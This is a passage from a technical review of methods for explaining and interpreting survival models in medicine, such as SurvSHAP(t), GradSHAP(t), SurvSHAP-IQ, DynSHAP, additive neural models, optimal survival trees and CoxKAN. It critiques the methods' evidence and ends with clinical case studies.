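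Krzyziński and colleagues expected the measure to be zero for every covariate in the Cox model, but a real sign change is possible there too. Suppose a patient's hazard equals the baseline hazard, while half the reference patients have 0.5 times the baseline and half have 1.7 times. When the cumulative baseline hazard is 0.1, the patient's survival is 0.7 percentage points above the reference average. When it reaches 2, the patient's survival is 6.5 points below the average, although no hazard ratio has changed. The sign can change for patients near the middle of a continuous covariate's range but not for a yes-or-no covariate, which is consistent with the zeros for x₁ and x₂ in the table.

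The forest also assigned part of the changing effect of x₁ to other covariates. The researchers consider this unsurprising, since no one specifies which covariate's effect changes, or how, when fitting a forest. A covariate whose true effect is constant may therefore have a SurvSHAP(t) curve that bends over time.

### Heart failure patients

Krzyziński and colleagues also applied the method to 299 heart failure patients from two hospitals in Faisalabad, Pakistan, using eight covariates. The forest again had the better integrated Brier score, 0.093 against 0.152, and the paper again mentions no separate test patients.

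For one patient, the forest's curve for ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) fell further and further below zero. The researchers concluded that ejection fraction became more important over time. Its contribution to the survival probability did grow but, as with Ehrlinger's plots, this does not by itself indicate that the hazard ratio changes.

A normalized version of SurvSHAP(t) makes time-dependent effects easier to identify. It divides each contribution by the sum of the absolute contributions at that time, giving each covariate's share. In the synthetic experiment, these shares stayed nearly constant for the Cox model. A share that changes markedly is better evidence of a time-dependent effect than a contribution that grows.

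Ejection fraction or serum creatinine, a marker of kidney function, ranked first in the forest's explanations 260 times across all patients. These two covariates also had almost equal permutation importance, 0.0456 and 0.0454. The forest and the Cox model differed on other covariates. For example, their curves for platelet count were inconsistent for the same patient. SurvSHAP(t) can reveal such differences, but it can't show which model is right.

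### Using a network's gradients

Neural networks allow a faster calculation. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly, and deep-learning software computes it for all inputs at once. In their 2025 paper on gradients, Langbein and colleagues use gradients to compute GradSHAP(t). The method averages each covariate's gradient along a straight line from a reference patient to the patient of interest. It then multiplies that average by the difference between the two patients' values for the covariate, and averages the results over many reference patients. As in SurvSHAP(t), the contributions at each time add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, apart from sampling error.

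The invented one-unit network from the section on black boxes shows how GradSHAP(t) differs from exact Shapley values. The network gives non-smokers aged 60 and 70 a log-risk score of 0, and smokers of the same ages scores of 0.5 and 1. With the 60-year-old non-smoker as the only reference, the Shapley values for the 70-year-old smoker are 0.75 for smoking and 0.25 for age. GradSHAP(t) averages the gradients along the straight line between the two patients. The hidden unit switches on a third of the way along, so the gradients average two thirds of their full values, which gives 0.67 for smoking and 0.33 for age. Both pairs add up to 1, but GradSHAP(t) only approximates the Shapley values. It also evaluates the network on inputs such as a one-third smoker, for which there is no training data.

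Langbein and colleagues timed the two methods on DeepSurv, Cox-Time and DeepHit networks with increasing numbers of covariates. GradSHAP(t) was faster in every configuration, and its lead grew with the number of covariates. Its contributions added up to the prediction about as accurately as those of SurvSHAP(t), even with few points along each line. Using more points increased the accuracy but took longer.

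The paper also says that GradSHAP(t) offers a better balance of speed and accuracy than SurvLIME, but its tests of speed and additivity compare GradSHAP(t) only with SurvSHAP(t). A third test included SurvLIME and used all three methods to rank five covariates of known importance for 300 patients. GradSHAP(t) and SurvSHAP(t) produced nearly identical rankings that mostly followed the true order. SurvLIME's rankings were closer to uniform, as in the earlier comparison by Krzyziński and colleagues.

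Another simulation shows why these curves can be useful even to someone who has already compared the models' accuracy. The researchers simulated 10,000 patients with one covariate that lowered the hazard until about time 1.6 and raised it afterwards. They trained the three networks on 9,500 of these patients.

| Network | C-index | Integrated Brier score | Explanations show the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
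| DeepSurv | 0.860 | 0.060 | No |
| Cox-Time | 0.850 | 0.058 | Yes |
| DeepHit | 0.805 | 0.095 | Yes |

DeepSurv assumes proportional hazards, so it can't represent a covariate effect that reverses over time, yet it had the best C-index and nearly the best Brier score. DeepHit learned the reversal but had the worst scores. Choosing between these models by score alone would favour DeepSurv, which misrepresents when the covariate is harmful.

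GradSHAP(t) also works with images, which don't provide sensible covariates for a Cox surrogate. Langbein and colleagues trained a version of DeepHit on 1,239 samples from patients with gliomas, a type of brain tumour, using tissue images, age, sex and two genetic markers. Its C-index was 0.713 on 266 test samples. The model predicted above-average survival for a 43-year-old man in the early months and below-average survival later. A mutation in an IDH gene, which is associated with a better outlook, contributed positively throughout but less at later times. The image contributed negatively, and a map showed which cells were responsible. The researchers warn that the explanations do not show what causes longer survival.

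### Pairs of covariates

In the two-covariate example, nodes and tumour size together lower the prediction by more than the sum of their separate effects. Fixing only the nodes changes the prediction by −15 points and fixing only tumour size changes it by −10, but fixing both changes it by −30. The remaining −5 points are the interaction. Ordinary Shapley values split it equally between the two covariates, giving −17.5 for nodes and −12.5 for tumour size.

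SurvSHAP-IQ, which Langbein and colleagues introduced in 2026, reports the interaction separately. At each time point it divides the prediction into the average, one contribution per covariate and one per pair. In the example, the contributions would be −15 for nodes, −10 for tumour size and −5 for the pair.

The researchers tested SurvSHAP-IQ on ten simulated scenarios with 1,000 patients and three covariates each. The log-risk scores ranged from a plain weighted sum to formulas with curved effects, interactions and effects that changed over time. For the fitted models, the contributions added up to the predicted survival curves with an average normalized error below 0.015. This mostly confirms that the software computes correctly, since the formula is designed to make the contributions add up. Plots of the individual contributions are more informative. In a scenario with curved effects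 and interactions, the plotted curves for a boosted-tree model were closer to those for the true survival function than were the curves for a Cox model without product terms. The boosted model was also somewhat more accurate, with a C-index of 0.70 compared with 0.66 for the Cox model.

Langbein and colleagues explained a boosted-tree model that predicts survival in uveal melanoma, an eye cancer, from nine covariates. A small tumour diameter and a low rate of cell division each raised predicted survival, but their interaction was negative. The researchers suggest that the model treats the two as partly redundant.

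Another possible explanation is that even a Cox model without product terms has interactions on the survival scale, as Proposition 3.5 of the same paper shows. In the earlier Cox example with two risk factors, if half the patients have each factor, a patient with neither has an interaction of −1.6 points early in follow-up. Two favourable values can therefore produce a negative interaction merely because survival can't rise above 100 percent. The model being explained also had a C-index of 0.927 on its 150 training patients and 0.758 on 77 others, so some of the patterns it learned are probably due to chance.

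**Breast cancer.** A second model combined tissue slides with eight clinical covariates from 990 patients. The slides had 523 patches on average, too many for SurvSHAP-IQ to treat each as a covariate, so the researchers explained only the six patches to which the network gave the most weight. For one patient, at 4.24 years, the absence of cancer in the lymph nodes interacted strongly with having had a lumpectomy, an operation for early-stage tumours. The explanation showed no interactions between the slide and the clinical covariates, but one patient at one time point is too little evidence to conclude that the network never combines them.

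Interactions found in a black-box model can also help an analyst choose a simpler one. For 1,151 HIV patients, SurvSHAP-IQ found a strong interaction between CD4 cell count and the Karnofsky score in a random survival forest, and Langbein and colleagues suggest adding an interaction term for the two to a Cox model. An analyst should first check whether the interaction is also present on the log-hazard scale, because the added term acts on that scale.

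In another forest, trained on 144 breast cancer patients with 70 gene measurements and six other covariates, none of the 2,850 pairs of covariates was among the 76 most important terms. The researchers see this as support for an additive Cox model. The result suggests that this forest gains little from interactions, but with so few patients it might have missed real ones.

The theory behind SurvSHAP-IQ covers models in which covariates multiply a baseline hazard. Its use with other models, such as DeepHit, is supported only by examples. The experiments go no further than pairs of covariates and about 70 covariates in total, and the number of terms grows rapidly if groups of three or more are included.

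### Correlated covariates

All these methods must supply values for covariates that are not yet fixed. The usual, marginal version takes them from the reference patients, ignoring the values already fixed. If the covariates include tumour diameter on ultrasound and on MRI, this can produce artificial patients whose tumour measures 5 cm on one scan and 1 cm on the other. The training data contain no such patients, so the model's predictions for them may be meaningless.

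The conditional version uses only values that are plausible given the fixed ones, but it can assign a contribution to a covariate that the model ignores. In a simulation from the SurvSHAP-IQ paper, x₁ had an effect that grew over time, while x₃ had no effect but was correlated with x₁ at 0.9. The marginal version assigned x₃ no contribution. The conditional version assigned it a contribution that changed over time, as well as interactions with both other covariates. The marginal version is therefore "true to the model", even though it creates unrealistic patients, and the conditional version is "true to the data".

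Correlation can affect the marginal version too. In a scenario where x₁ and x₃ interacted, Langbein and colleagues explained the same patient's true log-hazard with different reference data. The average separate contribution of x₁ was −0.62 when the covariates were independent and +1.78 when their correlation was 0.9, although the formula and the patient's values were the same. In scenarios without interactions, correlation made little difference.

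The same difficulty affects partial dependence, a simpler method that doesn't use Shapley values. It sets one covariate to a chosen value for every patient and averages the predicted survival curves, as in the earlier simulation of a treatment that helps at first and harms later. Individual conditional expectation also plots each patient's curves, which shows whether the effect differs between patients. If a treatment raises survival by 10 percentage points for half the patients and lowers it by 10 for the rest, the average effect is zero, but the individual curves show both groups.

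In their review, Langbein and colleagues simulated 3,000 patients with two highly correlated covariates that had equally strong but opposite effects. A forest's partial dependence curves were nearly flat for both covariates because they averaged over combinations of values that hardly occur in the data. Accumulated local effects recovered the strong effects in the right directions. This method divides a covariate's range into narrow intervals, computes the average change in prediction across each interval for the patients in it, and adds up these changes. It describes all patients together, so it can't explain one patient's prediction.

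### Patients measured repeatedly

So far, each covariate has had one value, recorded at the start. Hospitals often measure patients again at later visits, and some networks use the whole history. An explanation then involves both when a measurement was taken and how far ahead the model is predicting.

*DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) treats each combination of covariate and time interval as a separate feature, so bilirubin in the first year and bilirubin in the second year get separate Shapley values at each prediction time. Because successive measurements of the same patient are usually correlated, the paper also introduces a conditional version, Temporal DynSHAP, which uses a linear model to predict missing values from those in the previous interval.

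They tested both versions on 2,000 synthetic patients and two networks, DySurv and Dynamic-DeepHit. The table gives the root mean squared error against the true Shapley values.

| Explanation | DySurv | Dynamic-DeepHit |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal DynSHAP | 0.0032 | 0.0273 |
| Marginal DynSHAP (kernel version) | 0.0064 | 0.0135 |
| Random noise | 0.0077 | 0.0265 |

Temporal DynSHAP was twice as accurate as the marginal version on DySurv but half as accurate on Dynamic-DeepHit, where it did no better than noise by this measure. The comparison also favours the temporal version, because the true values were defined conditionally and the marginal version estimates a somewhat different quantity.

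On data from 312 patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, the marginal version attributed almost all of Dynamic-DeepHit's prediction to the last visit, while Temporal DynSHAP attributed more of it to earlier visits. A doctor would draw different conclusions from the two about whether the patient's history mattered. Both versions identified known risk markers such as bilirubin and albumin, but this doesn't show which is right about timing.

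*DynSurvX* (Nguyen and Guilloux, 2026) focuses on reducing computation. Its method first treats a covariate's whole history as one feature and selects the histories that matter most. It then splits each selected history into halves, keeps splitting the parts that contribute most, and stops when no part stands out. This took 41 to 80 percent less computing time than WindowSHAP, an earlier Shapley method for measurements over time. However, the first step can discard a covariate that matters only briefly, because its overall score may be low.

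DynSurvX explains one number, usually the expected remaining survival time up to a chosen limit. It can show that a recent rise in bilirubin shortened that time, but not whether the risk is in the next month or the next year. DynSHAP keeps that information by explaining survival at several prediction times.

Nguyen and Guilloux also found that models with similar accuracy can have quite different explanations. Three models had comparable, moderate accuracy for breast cancer patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, but two relied mainly on the tumour markers CEA and CA15-3, while the third relied mostly on CEA and spread more of the remaining importance over covariates such as age and stage. On simulated data, the most accurate model's explanations came closest to the true pattern. With a poor model, they say, it is unclear whether a discrepancy comes from the model or from the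 explanation method.

### Computing cost and readability

The amount of computation limits these methods most when there are many covariates. With ten covariates, SurvSHAP-IQ must estimate 55 contributions at each time, and in one test the estimates were unstable when the software sampled only 64 subsets. Repeated measurements add more features, so 18 covariates in ten time intervals become 180 features. A hospital that updates its predictions at every visit would have to repeat the calculation each time.

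It is less clear whether clinicians can use the results. For a model with eight covariates, a Cox table has eight coefficients that apply to every patient. SurvSHAP(t) gives eight curves for a single patient, and SurvSHAP-IQ gives 36. Krzyziński and colleagues think people without experience of explanation methods can read their plots. In the SurvSHAP-IQ paper, Langbein and colleagues call displaying interactions an open problem, and Anokhina and colleagues say they still need to compare DynSHAP with clinicians' judgement. None of the papers that introduce these methods reports testing whether clinicians understand the curves better than coefficients.

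The curves do have an advantage over hazard ratios because they express each contribution directly as a change in the patient's chance of survival, such as −11 points at five years. SurvSHAP(t) can therefore be useful even for a Cox model, whose coefficients are already available.

A practical compromise is to report the contributions only at the times that matter for the decision, such as one year and five years after surgery. For eight covariates, this gives a table of 16 numbers in percentage points. The doctor should still look at the full curves when choosing the times, to avoid missing an early harm.

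## Other survival models that can be read directly

SurvLIME and SurvSHAP(t) both explain models that nobody can read. A hospital can avoid this problem by choosing a model that can be read directly. By the end of the 1980s, statisticians had at least three kinds of readable survival model besides the Cox model, and researchers have since added more, including neural networks designed to be read. These models contradict the 2020 claim, which implies that only the Cox model can be read directly.

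### Stretching time and adding hazards

An accelerated failure time model describes the survival time T itself instead of the hazard:

log(T) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ + ε.

Here ε is random variation whose distribution the analyst chooses. Each coefficient measures how much a covariate stretches or shrinks survival time. If smoking has a coefficient of −0.69, it multiplies survival time by exp(−0.69), or about 0.5. A smoker then has the same chance of surviving 5 years as a comparable non-smoker has of surviving 10, so if the non-smoker's median survival is 10 years, the smoker's is 5.

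In the accelerated failure time model, the log of the survival time is a weighted sum of the covariates, so the model is linear in the same sense as the Cox model. Linearity therefore can't be a reason to single out the Cox model as interpretable.

The coefficients are also less sensitive to omitted variables. In the earlier trial with an undiscovered gene, the hazard ratio for treatment appeared to drift from 0.50 to 0.79 within two years. In an accelerated failure time model, a gene unrelated to treatment becomes part of ε, and treatment changes the average log survival time by the same amount as before. But the analyst has to choose a distribution for ε, which may be wrong. The survival curves of two patients also can't cross, so the model would miss a treatment that helps early and harms late.

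*SurvKAN* (Mastroleo, Archetti and colleagues, 2026) included such a model in a comparison on ten medical datasets. Its C-index was higher than the Cox model's on four datasets and lower on six, and averaged 0.689, compared with 0.696 for the Cox model. In the benchmark by Burk and colleagues, two models of this type ranked slightly ahead of the Cox model.

The Norwegian statistician Odd Aalen proposed another alternative in 1980, the additive hazards model:

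h(t) = b₀(t) + b₁(t)x₁ + … + bₚ(t)xₚ.

In an additive hazards model, each covariate adds to the hazard instead of multiplying it, and the amount can change over time. Suppose non-smokers have a relapse hazard of 0.010 per month, and smoking adds 0.005 in the first year and 0.015 in the second. In the second year, the model then predicts 15 more relapses per 1,000 patient-months for smokers than for non-smokers. After 24 months the cumulative hazard is 0.24 for non-smokers and 0.48 for smokers, so 79 percent of non-smokers and 62 percent of smokers are still free of relapse.

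The reader gets a curve over time for each covariate instead of one number. For a treatment that helps early and harms late, the curve starts below zero and ends above it. The main weakness is that nothing keeps the sum positive, so the predicted hazard for an unusual patient can be negative, which is impossible for a real hazard.

*ADHAM* (Ketenci, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) introduced a related neural model. It learns one hazard curve per covariate, and a patient's hazard is a weighted average of these curves. On SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill hospital patients, its C-index at the middle of three time horizons was 0.630, compared with 0.567 for the Cox model and 0.624 for a random survival forest. Its probabilities were no better than the Cox model's, with a Brier score of 0.222 for both. On FLCHAIN, a study of a blood protein and mortality, its Brier score was worse than the Cox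 model's, at 0.114 compared with 0.098.

The averaging may be partly responsible. The weights add up to 1, so a patient with several risk factors can't have a higher predicted hazard than the worst single-covariate curve. The explanation is also less simple than "one curve per covariate" suggests, because the weights depend on all the patient's covariates.

### Survival trees and what "optimal" means

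A single survival tree uses a few splits to divide patients into groups, each with its own survival curve. For example, a tree might first split patients by whether they have more than three positive nodes. Those who do have a 45 percent chance of being relapse-free at 24 months. The tree then splits the rest by tumour size, and the chance is 71 percent if the tumour is larger than 3 centimetres and 88 percent if it isn't. Tumour size affects the prediction only for patients with three or fewer positive nodes, and the analyst didn't have to specify this interaction in advance.

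In *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020), Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues trace survival trees back to the 1980s. Most software builds these trees greedily, picking the best first split and then the best split within each group, without revisiting earlier choices. Bertsimas and colleagues instead start with a complete random tree and revise its splits until no single change improves it, then repeat this from many other random trees. They call the results "globally optimized", but the search does not guarantee the best possible tree.

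Their score for a group is based on comparing its observed events with the number expected from the overall hazard. Splitting the four invented cancer patients by node count puts A and D in one group. That group has two relapses and the Nelson-Aalen estimate predicts one, so its hazard is twice the average. This scoring assumes that the ratio between the groups' hazards stays constant over time, as in a Cox model.

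Huisman, van der Linden and Demirović (2024), in another paper called *Optimal Survival Trees*, gave the first real guarantee of optimality. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Sparse Survival Trees*, did the same for a different objective:

integrated Brier score on the training data + λ × number of leaves.

If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it lowers the Brier score by more than 0.01. The user can also limit the tree's depth.

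To avoid building every possible tree, the software calculates the lowest value that any completed version of a partly built tree could reach. This limit includes error from the finished leaves and from patients who give the same answers to every available question, since no tree can separate those patients. If the limit is worse than the value of the best complete tree so far, the software discards all the completions at once. The search took only seconds on many of the datasets.

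The guarantee covers the objective on the training data, for the chosen λ, depth limit and candidate cut-offs. The tree may not give the best predictions for new patients, and a different sample could produce a different optimal tree. To save time, the software can use a forest's errors as a guess at the lower limit. The result is then certain to be optimal only if the forest does at least as well as the optimal tree on every training patient. Otherwise, the theory only limits how much worse the tree can be than the optimal one.

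Zhang and colleagues compared their trees with other models on five datasets, training on half of each dataset and testing on the other half. The table shows how much each model reduced the integrated Brier score relative to predicting the same survival curve for everyone, so higher is better.

| Test data | Optimal tree | Cox model | Random survival forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
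| Customer churn | 0.470 | 0.495 | 0.398 | 0.561 |
| Credit | 0.170 | 0.135 | 0.154 | 0.209 |
| Employee departures | 0.634 | 0.376 | 0.616 | 0.625 |
| Machine maintenance | 0.983 | 0.898 | 0.545 | 0.866 |
| Servo | 0.360 | 0.487 | 0.260 | 0.499 |

The tree beat the Cox model on three of the five datasets and beat the forest on all five. None of the datasets concerns patients, and the forests' trees had at most nine levels, which may have limited their performance. On the churn data, the tree's score fell from 0.602 in training to 0.470 in testing, so a guarantee about training data does not ensure similar performance on new cases.

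### A curve for each covariate

Additive models keep the sum in the Cox model but replace each weighted covariate with a curve:

log h(t) = log h₀(t) + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

A Cox model with splines has this form. So does CoxNAM, which uses a small neural network for each curve and has the same structure as the surrogate SurvNAM. Suppose the age curve is 0.5 at age 75 and the node curve is 0.6 at five nodes. A 75-year-old with five nodes then has a log-risk score of 1.1 and three times the reference hazard. Reading two values off the plots and adding them is hardly more work than using a table of coefficients. The curves remain readable because each covariate's contribution doesn't depend on the others.

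*CoxSE* shows how much accuracy the curves can recover and what they miss. The first three datasets in this table are simulated and have 50,000 subjects each. SEER is a US cancer registry, and the researchers used data from 458,117 of its patients. The scores are C-indexes.

| Data | Cox model | CoxNAM | DeepSurv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear effects | 0.677 | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| Squared effects | 0.501 | 0.753 | 0.753 |
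| Squared effects and an interaction | 0.500 | 0.708 | 0.779 |
| SEER | 0.801 | 0.839 | 0.844 |

On SEER, DeepSurv gained 0.043 over the Cox model, and CoxNAM gained 0.038 without any interactions. A model that can be read directly therefore achieved nearly all of the black box's improvement. In the simulation with an interaction, CoxNAM fell well short.

An analyst can add interactions as surfaces, each a function of two covariates. Ten covariates give 45 possible pairs, and the effect of age is spread over its own curve and up to nine surfaces. *BAM* (2026), which covers ordinary prediction rather than survival, argues that such surfaces often become too complex to audit.

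Additive curves can also mislead when there are no interactions. On the simulated linear data, CoxNAM predicted as well as the other models but ranked the three covariates incorrectly. The likely reason is that adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another changes the average size of each contribution without changing any prediction. *CoxSE* used that average size to rank the covariates. Shapley values, which measure contributions relative to the average, gave a different ranking for the same model. Centring each curve at zero would probably solve this.

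Correlated covariates are harder to deal with. Ketenci and colleagues give the example of the Glasgow Coma Score. Its verbal and eye responses are correlated, so an additive model can divide their joint effect in clinically implausible ways. They avoid this by fitting each covariate's curve separately, but then the curve for age also includes the effects of illnesses that become more common with age.

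**PseudoNAM** is an additive model that avoids the proportional hazards assumption by replacing each patient's outcome with a pseudo-value, which measures how much the group's estimated survival depends on that patient. For n patients, the pseudo-value is n times the survival estimate with everyone included, minus (n − 1) times the estimate without that patient. At 40 months, the four invented cancer patients have an estimated relapse-free probability of 0.375, or 0.333 without patient C. C's pseudo-value is therefore 4 × 0.375 − 3 × 0.333 = 0.5, even though C left the study at 22 months. A network can then learn additive curves from these values as if there were no censoring.

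**DyS.** In *Interpretable Prediction and Feature Selection for Survival Analysis*, Van Ness and Udell (2024) proposed DyS, a model with a separate curve for each covariate at each time point. It adds up the curves for each time point and, like DeepHit, turns the totals into event probabilities with softmax. It can also include surfaces for pairs of covariates.

Van Ness and Udell measured accuracy by time-dependent AUC, which is similar to the C-index but compares patients who have had the event by a given time with those who have not. On METABRIC, the breast cancer data, DyS scored 0.760, a forest 0.732, the Cox model 0.677 and PseudoNAM 0.641. On intensive-care data, DyS and the Cox model both scored 0.674. In predicting heart failure from the records of about 670,000 patients, DyS scored 0.826 using 45 to 65 features, while DeepHit scored 0.829 using all 2,410.

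A positive value on one of these plots doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk at that time, so the reader has to consider the plots for all the time points together. Suppose there are three time intervals and an event is equally likely in each. If a covariate adds 1 to the total for the first interval only, the probability of an event there rises from 33 to 58 percent. If it adds 1 to all three totals, the probabilities stay the same.

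### A different set of coefficients for each patient

*CoxSE* takes another approach to interactions. Its network computes coefficients for each patient and then uses them in a weighted sum:

f(x) = w₁(x)x₁ + … + wₚ(x)xₚ.

Each coefficient can depend on all the covariates, so the model can represent interactions. It matched DeepSurv on all five datasets in the paper, with a C-index of 0.779 on the simulated data with an interaction and 0.844 on SEER. Its explanations changed less between similar patients than those from CoxNAM or from DeepSurv with SHAP.

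The coefficients don't mean the same thing as those of a Cox model, though they look similar. The paper presents them as the sensitivity of the prediction to each covariate. Suppose a covariate contributes 3x² to the log-risk score and a patient's value is 2. The contribution is 12, so the coefficient is 12 / 2 = 6. But the curve's slope there is 12 per unit, so a doctor who reads the coefficient as the effect of a small increase will underestimate that effect by half.

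During training, a penalty pushes each coefficient towards the slope, but it can't remove this conflict for curved effects. The researchers tuned its strength to 0.5 on the linear data and to between 0.000003 and 0.00004 on the other four datasets, so it was weakest where the coefficients and slopes were most likely to differ. The model also has no single table of coefficients for all patients, so checking it as a whole is as hard as checking any other network.

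### Networks that reduce to formulas

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks have a learned curve on each connection, and their units only add up the results. *CoxKAN* (Knottenbelt, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used such a network for the log-risk score of a proportional hazards model. After training, the software removes weak connections and tries to replace each remaining curve with a standard function. Without hidden layers or these two steps, the model would be a Cox model with splines.

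For a set of breast cancer data, the result was a sum with one term per covariate. The term for positive nodes was

−1.2 × exp(−0.02 × (nodes + 0.4)²).

In the CoxKAN formula, the hazard rises by a factor of 1.7 from zero to five nodes and again from five to ten, but by a factor of only 1.15 from ten to twenty. The Cox model for the same data has a coefficient of 0.06 per node, so it multiplies the hazard by 1.35 for every five nodes. The CoxKAN formula is more informative here, and readers can still evaluate it with a calculator.

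The formula for the SUPPORT data is much harder to follow. It contains the terms 0.03 × tan(0.02 × white cell count − 4) and −0.06 × sin(0.08 × respiration rate + 0.2), along with a curve for the interaction between age and cancer. The researchers found a formula for that curve too,

x − sin(x + tanh(sin(x + 0.2)) − 0.8),

and concede that its value for interpretation is "debatable". They did better by plotting it, which showed that risk rises steeply with age in patients without cancer but not in those with non-metastatic cancer.

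The printed formula at least lets readers find mistakes. With its coefficients as rounded, the tangent term multiplies the hazard by 26 at a white cell count of 121 and divides it by 16 at 122. Such counts are rare but do occur in leukaemia. The same fault in an ordinary network could easily go unnoticed.

SurvKAN, the model of Mastroleo and colleagues, adds time as an input in order to drop the proportional hazards assumption. They publish two formulas, one of which, for METABRIC, is

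log h(t) = 1.73 × time + 0.26 × chemotherapy + 1.29 × sin(0.61 × age − 0.78) + 0.28.

In both published formulas, time appears only in a separate term, so the ratio between two patients' hazards never changes. Both are therefore proportional hazards models with an exponentially rising baseline, though the full network may be able to represent other models.

CoxKAN's formula for METABRIC also includes three genes, none of which appears in SurvKAN's. In Mastroleo and colleagues' comparison, the two kinds of model had nearly the same C-index on these data, 0.649 and 0.647. A readable formula shows how one model works, but another model with different covariates may predict equally well. Across the ten datasets, SurvKAN's average C-index was 0.711 and the Cox model's was 0.696, but the confidence intervals were wide and overlapped on most datasets.

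### Shallow trees with evolved questions

A shallow tree can be inaccurate because each question uses only one covariate. In *Evolving Features vs Evolving Entire Trees with GP for Interpretable Survival Analysis*, Schlender, Bosman and Alderliesten (2026) create questions that combine several covariates. They do this with genetic programming, which improves formulas through random variation and selection.

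A simulation illustrates why a survival tree may need to consider its splits together. The patients' outlook depends on whether exactly one of the conditions x₀² + x₁² ≤ 0.6 and x₀ × x₁ ≤ 0 holds. Neither condition is informative alone, so a greedy tree, which picks one split at a time, gains little by starting with either. A greedy tree using the original covariates had an integrated Brier score of 0.106, compared with 0.074 for the true grouping (lower is better). It reliably found the grouping only when these two conditions were the only splits available. Methods that evolved such conditions and considered the splits together also found it.

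The researchers also tested trees with at most eight leaves on two breast cancer datasets. The scores for the Cox model, DeepSurv and CoxKAN come from earlier papers that used the same test patients.

| Model | C-index, GBSG | C-index, METABRIC |
|---|---|---|
| Cox model | 0.656 | 0.632 |
| DeepSurv | 0.668 | 0.643 |
| CoxKAN formula | 0.683 | 0.650 |
| Greedy tree, original covariates | 0.643 | 0.606 |
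| Optimal tree, original covariates | 0.639 | 0.620 |
| Greedy tree, evolved numerical features | 0.684 | 0.657 |
| Tree with evolved structure and questions | 0.676 | 0.661 |

With the evolved features, the greedy tree went from performing worse than the Cox model to performing as well as CoxKAN. But Schlender and colleagues report the best of many evolved trees, apparently chosen by its score on the test patients, which makes the results look better than they would on new data.

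Reading one of these trees also requires understanding its questions, and the number of leaves doesn't measure how hard that is. A doctor would recognise weight divided by height squared as body mass index, but might not know how to interpret a node count multiplied by a receptor level.

### The case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 paper that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions and stop trying to explain black boxes. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, while any other explanation must be wrong about some cases, and users may not know which. She also disputed that readable models have to be less accurate, at least on data with meaningful covariates.

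SurvLIME's failures support the first point. The argument is weaker against SurvSHAP(t), which divides up the black box's own predictions instead of replacing it with a simpler model. Its results still depend, though, on which reference patients are chosen and how it treats correlated covariates. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. CoxNAM recovered most of DeepSurv's advantage on SEER, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests, boosted trees beat the optimal tree on three of five datasets. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) also warns that the restrictions that make a model readable can reduce its accuracy.

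The best reply to Rudin is that a less accurate model can also harm patients. If a network identifies more of the patients who will die without intensive care, replacing it with a less accurate but readable model could lead to more deaths, even if every doctor understands the replacement. With tissue images, there may be no readable model that uses the same information. In their review, Langbein and colleagues add that real data often violate the Cox model's assumptions, and they recommend explanation methods for classical models too.

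Zhang and colleagues, who include Rudin, write that in high-stakes decisions "practitioners are ethically unable to use uninterpretable models". That claim is too strong, since they also say it is unclear whether sparse survival models can match black boxes. A more defensible rule for tabular data is to try several readable models first, and to use a black box only if it predicts clearly better for the hospital's own patients. A plain Cox model is too weak a baseline for that comparison.

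### Whether a readable model has to be linear

A survival model can be interpretable without being linear. A person can work out a prediction from a small survival tree, which has no weighted sum, or from an additive model, which can have a curve for every covariate. The Cox model is also not the only linear one, since accelerated failure time models and Aalen's model use weighted sums too. All of these models existed decades before the 2020 claim.

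Linearity isn't enough to make a model interpretable either. *CoxSE* writes every prediction as a weighted sum, but almost any function can be written that way if the weights may differ from patient to patient. The coefficients explain the whole model only if they are the same for everyone, and even then a Cox model with 1,689 gene probes is too large for a reader to understand. If a model has a few familiar covariates that aren't strongly correlated, fixed coefficients are enough to show how it reaches a prediction, and that part of the 2020 claim is correct.

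## How explanations of survival models are used in clinical studies

Clinical researchers who publish explanations of survival models usually fit a Cox model and a random survival forest or neural network to their hospital's records, compare the models' scores, and plot explanations for the whole group and for one or two patients. In the studies below, doctors applied existing software to their own medical questions, whereas the heart failure and uveal melanoma examples in the section on follow-up time came from researchers demonstrating new methods.

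### Four explanations for one heart attack patient

*Survival prediction modelling in patients with acute ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers 893 patients in Kunming, China, with a severe type of heart attack, usually caused by a blocked coronary artery. During follow-up, 82 died. The lasso selected 11 covariates, including the GRACE score, a standard risk score based on age, blood pressure, kidney function and other factors. A random survival forest had a C-index of 0.941, compared with 0.771 for a Cox model. The paper describes no separate test patients, and forests score much better on their own training data than on new patients, so overfitting may explain much of this gap.

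The researchers then used the survex package to explain both models' predictions for patient 204, who had a high GRACE score of 181, a low diastolic blood pressure of 51 and no signs of heart failure (Killip class I). They highlighted these factors:

| Method | Cox model | Random survival forest |
|---|---|---|
| SurvSHAP(t) | Normal blood lipids raise survival | Myoglobin raises survival |
| SurvLIME | Globulin raises survival, GRACE score lowers it | Blood pressure and globulin raise survival, Killip class and GRACE score lower it |

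The two methods highlight different factors even for the same model, and two of SurvLIME's entries for the forest appear to have the direction of the effect reversed. Killip class I is the mildest of four classes, and 69 percent of survivors were in it, compared with 39 percent of those who died. A diastolic pressure of 51 is far below the group's average of 81, and survivors had slightly higher pressures than those who died.

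This is probably because survex multiplies each coefficient by the patient's value. If the researchers coded the Killip classes as 1 to 4, a positive coefficient makes even class 1, the best, look harmful. If higher blood pressure is protective in the local model, a pressure of 51 still counts as protective, although it is worse than average. Measuring both values as differences from the average patient's would reverse both signs.

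Shi and colleagues judged fidelity by eye. They wrote that the survival estimate could be considered relatively accurate because the forest's curve and the local Cox model's curve were "somewhat close". A close match suggests that the local model reproduces the forest's prediction, but it doesn't show that the prediction is accurate or confirm the coefficients. They also concluded that such explanations could guide precision treatment, although the study did not test any treatment.

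### Children after stem cell transplantation

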